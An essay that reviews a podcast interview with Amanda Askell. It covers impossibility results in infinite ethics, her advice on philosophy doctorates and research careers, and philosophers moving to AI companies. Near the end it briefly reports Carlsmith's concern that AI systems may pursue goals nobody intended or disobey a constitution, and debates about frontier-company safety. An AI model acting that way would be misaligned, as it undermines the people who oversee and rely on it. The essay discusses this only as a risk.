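Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, give a short proof that some worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose an infinite population is divided into two infinite groups, the Reds and the Blues. In the red world every Red has a wellbeing of 1 and every Blue has 0, and in the blue world it is the other way round. Suppose the red world is better. Now let each Red trade places with a Blue in both worlds. This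 turns the red world into the blue world and vice versa, so the blue world must be better, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that the blue world can't be better either.

The two worlds can't be equally good. If they were, lowering one Red, Ruth, from 1 to 0 in the red world would make that world worse than it was, by Pareto, and so worse than the blue world. But infinitely many other Reds remain, enough to pair off with all the Blues. If the two people in each pair trade places and Ruth, who has 0 in both worlds, stays where she is, each world again becomes the other. The blue world would then have to be worse than the red one, which is a contradiction.

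Askell's own example is more disturbing than being unable to rank the Reds against the Blues. Clement and Stormy are two worlds with no people in common, and each is an endless chain of islands with four people on each. On every island in Clement three people are happy and one is sad, while on every island in Stormy one is happy and three are sad. Clement seems obviously better. Askell sorts each population into three infinite groups and adds an exact copy of each world with the two populations swapped. The swap is possible because you can spread an infinite group thickly or thinly over the islands. A dash means that a group doesn't exist in that world.

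| World | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clement | happy | sad | sad | – | – | – |
| Stormy | – | – | – | happy | happy | sad |
| Copy of Clement | – | – | – | happy | sad | sad |
| Copy of Stormy | happy | happy | sad | – | – | – |

Suppose Clement is at least as good as Stormy. Stormy is better than the copy of Clement, since group E is happier in Stormy and nobody is sadder. The copy of Clement is at least as good as the copy of Stormy, since the copies must rank the same way as the originals. And the copy of Stormy is better than Clement, since group B is happier in the copy of Stormy and nobody is sadder. By transitivity, Clement would be better than itself, which is impossible, so Clement isn't at least as good as Stormy. A similar argument with different groups shows that Stormy isn't at least as good as Clement.

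Incomparable pairs of infinite worlds are typical. Suppose two players each flip a coin every round, and a player wins the round by getting heads while the other gets tails. Over infinitely many rounds, both players will almost certainly win infinitely often. Likewise, if you pick two infinite worlds at random, infinitely many people will almost certainly be better off in the first and infinitely many others better off in the second, which makes the worlds incomparable.

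### What it costs to give up each claim

If you reject transitivity, one outcome can be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. It is then hard to say what anyone should do, unless you say that every choice is permissible or that none is.

Whether to accept permutation depends partly on metaphysics. Some philosophers think you couldn't have had different ancestors, and few think a hamster could have been a human. But Askell argues that much of the incomparability remains even if people trade places only in ways that respect these limits. The new pair of worlds can differ from the original pair in ways that don't matter ethically, such as hair colour.

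Without qualitativeness, it could matter whether a happy person is Barack Obama or someone exactly like him. That seems unfair, and it is hard to see how anyone could build a sensible ranking from such facts.

Askell told Wiblin that if she only wanted to avoid incomparability, she might reject Pareto, though she really dislikes that option. The most promising replacement is expansionism, which compares the total wellbeing in larger and larger regions of space and time. It ranks Clement above Stormy, which is attractive. But it also ranks Clement above the copy of Stormy, where exactly the same people exist and infinitely many of them are happier. It can't rank the two spheres, because the result depends on how fast the regions grow in time relative to space.

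Wiblin has never found Pareto very intuitive, since he thinks experiences matter, not who has them. Askell has some sympathy for this, but experiences have even less structure than people. If you can't match an experience in one world with the same experience in another, all you know about most infinite worlds is that they contain infinitely many good experiences and infinitely many bad ones.

The remaining option is to accept incomparability and look for a way to act despite it. You could ignore the possibility that the universe is infinite and do whatever is best if it is finite. Askell objects that you would then have to choose helping Bob a little over an action that would make infinitely many people better off if the universe is infinite, even one with a chance of rescuing them from hell. You could instead ignore only those outcomes that are incomparable with a possible outcome of some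 other action. But every action may have such outcomes, which might leave nothing to base a decision on.

### Attempts to rank infinite worlds

Goodman and Lederman have since shown more precisely how much ranking is possible. They study a rule that adds up each person's gain or loss in going from one world to another. The second world is at least as good as the first if the sum is zero or more, or positive infinity, whatever order you add in. They prove that if each world contains only finitely many different levels of wellbeing, no ranking that satisfies their axioms can compare more pairs of worlds than this rule does.

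Besides Pareto and a principle about trading places, their axioms include one called quasi-independence. If one world is at least as good as another, this must remain true when you blend each with a third world in the same proportions, person by person. The axiom excludes some egalitarian views, and without it more worlds can be compared. For example, a world where infinitely many people have 2 and everyone else has 0 could be better than a world where the first group has 0 and everyone else has 1. Someone who doubts quasi-independence may therefore be able to reduce the incomparability, but not in the case of the Reds and the Blues. Goodman and Lederman also found that one of the later results in Askell's thesis relies on assumptions that can't all hold. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on that result.

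Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, still adds up value but uses the hyperreals, a number system with infinitely many different infinite values. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals the infinite number ω, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω − 1, so even a loss of one unit changes the total. This avoids infinitarian paralysis for a stream of wellbeing over time, but the sum depends on the order. Delaying the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one period gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, which is worth ω less. Ord accepts this because taking 1 from every period gives the same stream, which must be worse under the Pareto principle. He doesn't see how to apply the method to a set of people with no order. He can apply it to wellbeing spread through space, but only by measuring from a central point, and there is no basis in physics for choosing one.

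Giving people smaller and smaller weights to keep the total finite doesn't reliably work either. Joe Carlsmith points out in *On infinite ethics* that wellbeing can grow as fast as the weights shrink. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the wellbeing levels are 2, 4, 8, …, the weighted total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite and stays infinite if everyone becomes a million times better off.

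Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post prompted by the interview, objected to treating so many infinite worlds as incomparable. If you give someone chocolate ice cream, they seem better off, and we should be able to judge this without worrying about the rest of the cosmos. Askell can agree if nothing else changes, because the Pareto principle then ranks the two worlds. But something else nearly always changes, since handing over the ice cream, like helping the old lady across the road, affects who is born later. If the effects never end, infinitely many people may be better off and infinitely many worse off.

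Pareto also applies only when the same people exist in both worlds. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) shows that extending it to populations of different sizes leads to contradictions unless you make highly arbitrary assumptions about when a life is worth living. Askell notes that if our actions affected only finitely many people, we could still rank the results by mild extensions of Pareto. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson find that infinite predictable effects create serious unresolved problems, including for longtermism, the view that our actions matter most for their effect on the far future.

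### Drawing lessons from an impossibility

Wiblin had expected infinite ethics to produce fanatics who would sacrifice anything for a tiny chance of infinite good. By the end, he and Askell agree that we are "more paralyzed than fanatical". She says the result made her slightly less confident in moral theory, especially consequentialism. But she isn't sure it should turn anyone against moral realism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks.

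A small change of mind seems about right. Askell herself compares ethical theories with physical ones, and when excellent physical theories conflict under extreme conditions, physicists usually conclude that a theory needs replacing, not that there are no facts about physics. The theorem does undermine a realist who expected the true theory to satisfy every plausible axiom. It is less clear why the theorem should count against consequentialism more than its rivals, since, as she says, any theory that cares about how many people an action affects has to give something up.

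Theories with strict prohibitions also have trouble with cluelessness. Wiblin imagines a theory that forbids any action with too high a risk of leading to a rights violation, however far in the future. Since every action changes who will exist, every action might exceed the limit, and the theory would then forbid them all. Askell agrees that this would be a dilemma, but thinks more moderate theories can avoid it by denying that we are responsible for what other people later choose. On this view, if something you do leads to Jane's birth and Jane later commits a robbery, the robbery is Jane's fault. Wiblin takes the dilemma as a practical reason to prefer theories on which a harm that is twice as likely is twice as bad. But weighing outcomes by their probability also lets a tiny credence in an infinite outcome outweigh everything else.

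Askell's main lesson is about moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is correct rather than about facts. She thinks nobody should act as if one theory or set of principles were definitely true. The theorem only partly supports this. If five claims can't all be true, your credences in them can't add up to more than 4, so if you find them equally plausible, you can't give any of them more than 0.8. But you could be certain of four and reject the fifth. Askell expects people to do something like this, with those who already doubted transitivity giving it up. The better argument for humility is that careful people disagree about which claim to reject, and every choice has a result that most of them find hard to accept.

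Humility doesn't settle what to do, either. A common proposal is to weight each theory's evaluation of an action by your credence in the theory, but a theory that treats two actions as incomparable provides no comparison of them to weight.

Askell considers these problems important but not urgent, and would like to think they don't mean much for anyone's daily decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Bob, where she argued that even a small chance of helping infinitely many people could outweigh a certain benefit. If she is right, such a chance could affect what we should do today. Her best defence is that real choices are rarely as simple as that case. When infinitely many people may gain and infinitely many may lose whatever we do, we have no better option to switch to.

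As with cluelessness, Askell's one practical conclusion is that we should leave room for future people to work on the problem. Here that also means not committing ourselves to a theory that would prevent them from doing so. Carlsmith reaches a similar view in *On infinite ethics*, where his current guess is that we should help civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future. This is sensible advice if the universe is finite, or if our effects on it are. If our effects are infinite, a future with wise philosophers and one without them may also be incomparable, and then Askell's own theorem leaves her unable to say that the first is better.

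## Advice to philosophers on doctorates, research and AI

Askell spent six and a half years on a doctorate about a problem she doesn't consider urgent. Near the end of the interview, Wiblin asks her which problems are urgent and how she will decide what to do next.

AI comes up in only a few exchanges. When Wiblin asks for the most urgent questions in philosophy and related areas, Askell names the ethics and policy of new technology, with AI policy as a prime example. She also names the problem of choosing between causes, and would like someone to work out how much useful information an investment produces. When Wiblin asks whether she could imagine joining an organisation that focuses on AI, she says she is already moving her research there, because AI raises many ethical and policy issues that are "tractable and important and interesting". The rest of her advice is general and applies equally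 to philosophers interested in other topics, such as prisons.

### Whether to do a doctorate

Askell thinks far fewer people should train as philosophers. She enjoyed her doctorate and learned a lot, but she isn't sure she would do it again, or on the same topics. Her main objection is the time it takes. She spent two years on a master's degree before the doctorate. An academic career would probably then require a temporary research post and five to seven years on the tenure track, the probationary period before a university decides whether to offer a permanent job. Teaching and administration take up much of that period, and the research has to suit the leading journals. She says a philosopher may need 14 years or more of postgraduate study and work before choosing topics freely.

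Askell thinks people who don't want to be academics are often better off with a degree other than a philosophy doctorate. Philosophy programmes prepare students to teach the whole subject, so someone interested in ethics also has to study metaphysics, logic and the history of philosophy. Employers often don't know what a philosophy doctorate involves, since the graduate may have worked on free will, neuroscience or decision theory. Askell sometimes describes her own research as bordering on economics so that people will engage with it. She suggests that if a think tank wants economists, it's probably easier to get in with a doctorate in economics.

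Askell values what philosophy teaches, such as how to analyse arguments, but she suspects there are quicker ways to learn it. One of her teaching methods takes minutes to explain. If a columnist argues that animals feel pain and that causing pain for pleasure is wrong, so eating meat is wrong, Askell would have students deny the conclusion and ask whether that denial and the two premises could all be true together. Here they could, because someone might eat an animal that died painlessly, so the argument is invalid as it stands. If they couldn't all be true, the students would pick the least plausible of the three, and a student who picked a premise would have found where they disagree with the columnist. Askell has seen struggling students improve a great deal once she worked out what they were missing, though she calls it only a hypothesis that people can learn this kind of thinking.

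### The job figures

Askell told Wiblin that she hadn't looked up how many doctorates and permanent jobs there are, and that she wouldn't be surprised if the numbers were horrifying. Lassiter (2024), in *Secondary Job cycle, January*, found that over ten years philosophy employers advertised an average of 217 tenured or tenure-track jobs and 302 fixed-term jobs a year. In the main hiring season, the number of tenured and tenure-track jobs stayed flat while the number of fixed-term jobs grew. Some of the permanent jobs were senior posts closed to new graduates. From 2014 to 2022, American universities awarded more philosophy doctorates than there were junior jobs advertised, and the gap widened. New graduates also compete with people who trained abroad and with earlier graduates who are still looking.

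The market may not have got much worse since then. In *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, Jennings reports that permanent academic placement "looks steady", based on a survey completed at the end of 2025, though a steady rate could still leave many graduates without a permanent post. According to Daily Nous' *Placement & AOS*, people who graduated between 2021 and 2026 in value theory, which includes ethics, or in the history of philosophy were more likely to have permanent academic jobs than those in areas such as metaphysics or logic.

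Publishing matters as much as Askell feared. Daily Nous' *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market* (2026) reports that philosophers have typically published about four or five articles by the time they get a first permanent job. Graduates who get permanent jobs have often taught less by the end of their doctorates than those who don't. These figures support her warning to anyone who wants an academic career. They don't show whether a doctorate is a mistake for someone who would be happy outside universities, because that depends on what else that person could have done with the time.

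### Choosing problems and employers

Askell thinks academics tend to choose problems because they are interesting puzzles and treat importance as a bonus. She would rather ask first how important a problem is and how soon somebody needs to solve it, and then what she is good at. If a field lacks clear explanations of its ideas, someone who writes well might contribute most by providing them rather than by doing new research.

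Askell finds out what she is good at mostly by doing things and asking people about the results. They might tell her that a piece of work was really good, or that she is good at something a million others already do well. She also prefers projects at the edge of her ability to comfortable ones, because she learns more about what she can do and picks up new skills. People go from terrible to pretty good quickly, but from pretty good to excellent very slowly. After years of slow improvement, she wanted to learn things she was bad at.

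She also wanted to explore before committing to a role. A job with prescribed duties puts you in what she calls exploit mode. She planned to spend some time on topics she thought important, so that she could later tell an employer what she was good at and why it mattered. This follows from her views on the value of information. But career gaps hurt candidates in academic philosophy, she says, because people assume they either failed to get a job or aren't committed. She had been working towards an academic job since she was about 21, and she describes herself as naturally very risk averse.

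Askell tries to be closer to risk neutral because she wants her career to do as much good as possible. Risk neutrality suits that goal because the world gets the average result of many people's gambles. But each person has to live with the result of their own, and she had learned that she can't do good work while worrying about losing her job and home. So she treats a secure income and health insurance as conditions for good research. This limits who can follow her advice, because exploring is much easier with savings or a prestigious degree.

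Askell points out that before tenure, academics lack research freedom in the usual sense of being able to work on anything they like. A philosopher with an important paper on how to value the information from a charity programme may have to set it aside if no good journal would publish it. A think tank with a narrow remit could offer that philosopher more freedom if it wanted the paper. When considering an employer, she would therefore ask whether its aims match her own and whether she could do the work she thinks matters.

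### What Askell did next

Two months after the episode appeared, Askell joined the policy team at OpenAI. In a 2019 paper with Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, she argued that competition can lead AI companies to underinvest in safety even when they would all be better off if everyone invested more. They treated this as a problem of cooperation, which is easier when companies trust each other and have less to lose if a rival breaks its word. In another paper that year, she and Geoffrey Irving argued that AI safety needs social scientists, because what an AI system learns about human values by asking people questions depends on their biases and how they reason. They proposed studying this with experiments in which people play the part of the AI.

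In 2021 Askell moved to Anthropic, where she leads the team that shapes the character of its AI model, Claude. She is the primary author of Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), she said it explains Claude's position in the world so that the model can use good judgement in difficult cases, while remaining very responsive to human oversight for now. Philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests gave feedback on it. Someone had told her that Claude avoids mentioning religion when it talks about grief, though many religious people would find that helpful. Askell hopes to consult the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States, and then in other countries. This resembles her 2018 advice to research an opponent's worldview before arguing with it.

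Her career doesn't prove that her advice is right. She left a leading department just before her new field began to grow enormously, and philosophers who skipped academic applications and found no other work are unlikely to give interviews about it. Her career also doesn't fit the advice perfectly. She doubted that a philosophy doctorate was worth the time, but she clearly uses hers in her present job. She also expected to stop exploring once she had a job, but she moved from policy research to training models while employed.

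### Philosophers at AI companies

Other philosophers have followed Askell into AI companies. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and five people at Google DeepMind. A July update adds Harvey Lederman, who is joining Anthropic to work on alignment and character. His paper with Goodman extended the results of Askell's thesis. Levinstein is giving up a permanent post at the University of Illinois, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

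These are small numbers beside 217 permanent academic jobs a year. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called departures from philosophy departments a haemorrhage. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) called this "obviously nonsense", because there are still far more philosophy doctorates than jobs and only a handful of people are leaving. A commenter on the Daily Nous list, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, found that most positions at AI firms required hands-on programming. Even a philosophy doctorate about AI may therefore be the wrong degree for an AI company, which supports Askell's advice to choose a degree that suits the job. Another commenter, Samuel Elgin, does consultancy work that needs no programming. He gives a model a moral dilemma, challenges the weak points of its answer and writes up how well it reasoned.

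Some academics doubt that these jobs are good for philosophy. Moneywise quotes Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, on the "big risk of ethics-washing", in which a company hires philosophers mainly to look ethical. It also quotes Daniel Fogal, who says the best philosophy tends to happen slowly and not in response to market demands.

Universities are also showing more interest in philosophers who work on AI. Lassiter, in *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, counted advertisements on the main English-language site for academic philosophy jobs. The share that mentioned AI rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025, with an uncertainty of 10 to 15% in any year's count. A philosopher who wants to study AI can now do so in a university more easily than in 2018. But one commenter advised job seekers to publish something on AI whatever their real interests, and to return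 to those interests once hired. Askell complained about this kind of constraint, though this one favours her subject.

### Exploring when time is short

Askell's advice to explore assumes you will have time to use what you learn. Suppose a philosopher can take a job now that does 5 units of good a year (the numbers are invented). If she explores for a year first, she does no good that year. She then has an even chance of finding a job that does 8 units a year, and otherwise takes the first job, which is still open, so she can expect to do 6.5 units a year from then on. In the last column of the table, she explores while working in a job that does 3 units of good that year.

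| Years in which her work matters | Take the job now | Explore for a year first | Explore in a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| 30 | 150 | 188.5 | 191.5 |

With 30 years left, a year of exploring is clearly worthwhile. With four years left, it is slightly worse than starting work, and with two years left, even exploring in a job isn't worthwhile.

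Someone entering AI research may not have 30 years in which their work matters. Venegas (2026), in *Amanda Askell, la filósofa que enseña a pensar a la IA*, quotes Askell as saying that AI will in time be a much better philosopher than she is, and better at every part of her job. That could take three years or thirty. A doctorate of five to seven years started in 2026 will end between 2031 and 2033, so a short timeline strengthens Askell's case against doctorates. It also strengthens the case for leaving questions like infinite ethics until later, when AI may be able to help with them, but work on the values of AI systems can't be postponed in the same way.

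On the other hand, old knowledge becomes less useful when a field changes quickly, as in the bandit problems where the machines keep changing. A philosopher who chose the best topic in 2018 may need to look again. So a philosopher in a hurry still has reason to explore, but in short, frequent trials, preferably while working in a job that does some good.

### Whether a frontier company can share your aims

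After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's constitution, partly for what he would learn. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that this might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that the chance is good enough to be worth getting "more direct data on". He expects to learn a great deal even if he doesn't stay.

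His aims only partly match the company's. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He is much more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to try. But he would feel worse about the present situation if Anthropic didn't exist, because he thinks it is unusually likely to do useful things that only leading companies can do well. On balance he thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks he could be right to work there even if the company didn't do more good than harm, as long as his own work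 did good.

Carlsmith also considers an objection to this job, that improving a constitution won't help much if the main danger is AI that disobeys it. He gives this some weight, but replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions, and that a constitution's content may affect how well a model obeys it.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, reached a different conclusion in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he played down the risks for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and he asks readers to consider whether they are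 doing the same. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The letter is partly a recruitment appeal for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI meant to be safe by design.

Bengio and Carlsmith both think the risk is unacceptable and want the world to slow down, but they disagree about what one more safety researcher changes. Carlsmith thinks someone inside an AI company can improve a model and also help to restrain the industry, for example by sharing evidence of danger. Bengio thinks that person would do more good elsewhere. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and people close to the work disagree. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported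 that key staff who remained there endorsed the warning. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems.

Benton's reason is that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Askell and her co-authors made a similar argument in 2019. If they are right, a company can sincerely share your aims and still act against them to avoid falling behind its rivals. Askell's two questions about an employer don't cover this risk. They are adequate for a think tank, where the worst likely outcome is that nobody reads your paper. Someone considering a frontier AI company should also ask what the company will do under pressure, including on projects they wouldn't work on.

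They should also make sure they can afford to leave. Carlsmith intends to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if his Anthropic shares lost their value. Askell recommended a secure income because it helps people do good work, but at a company like Anthropic it also makes quitting easier.
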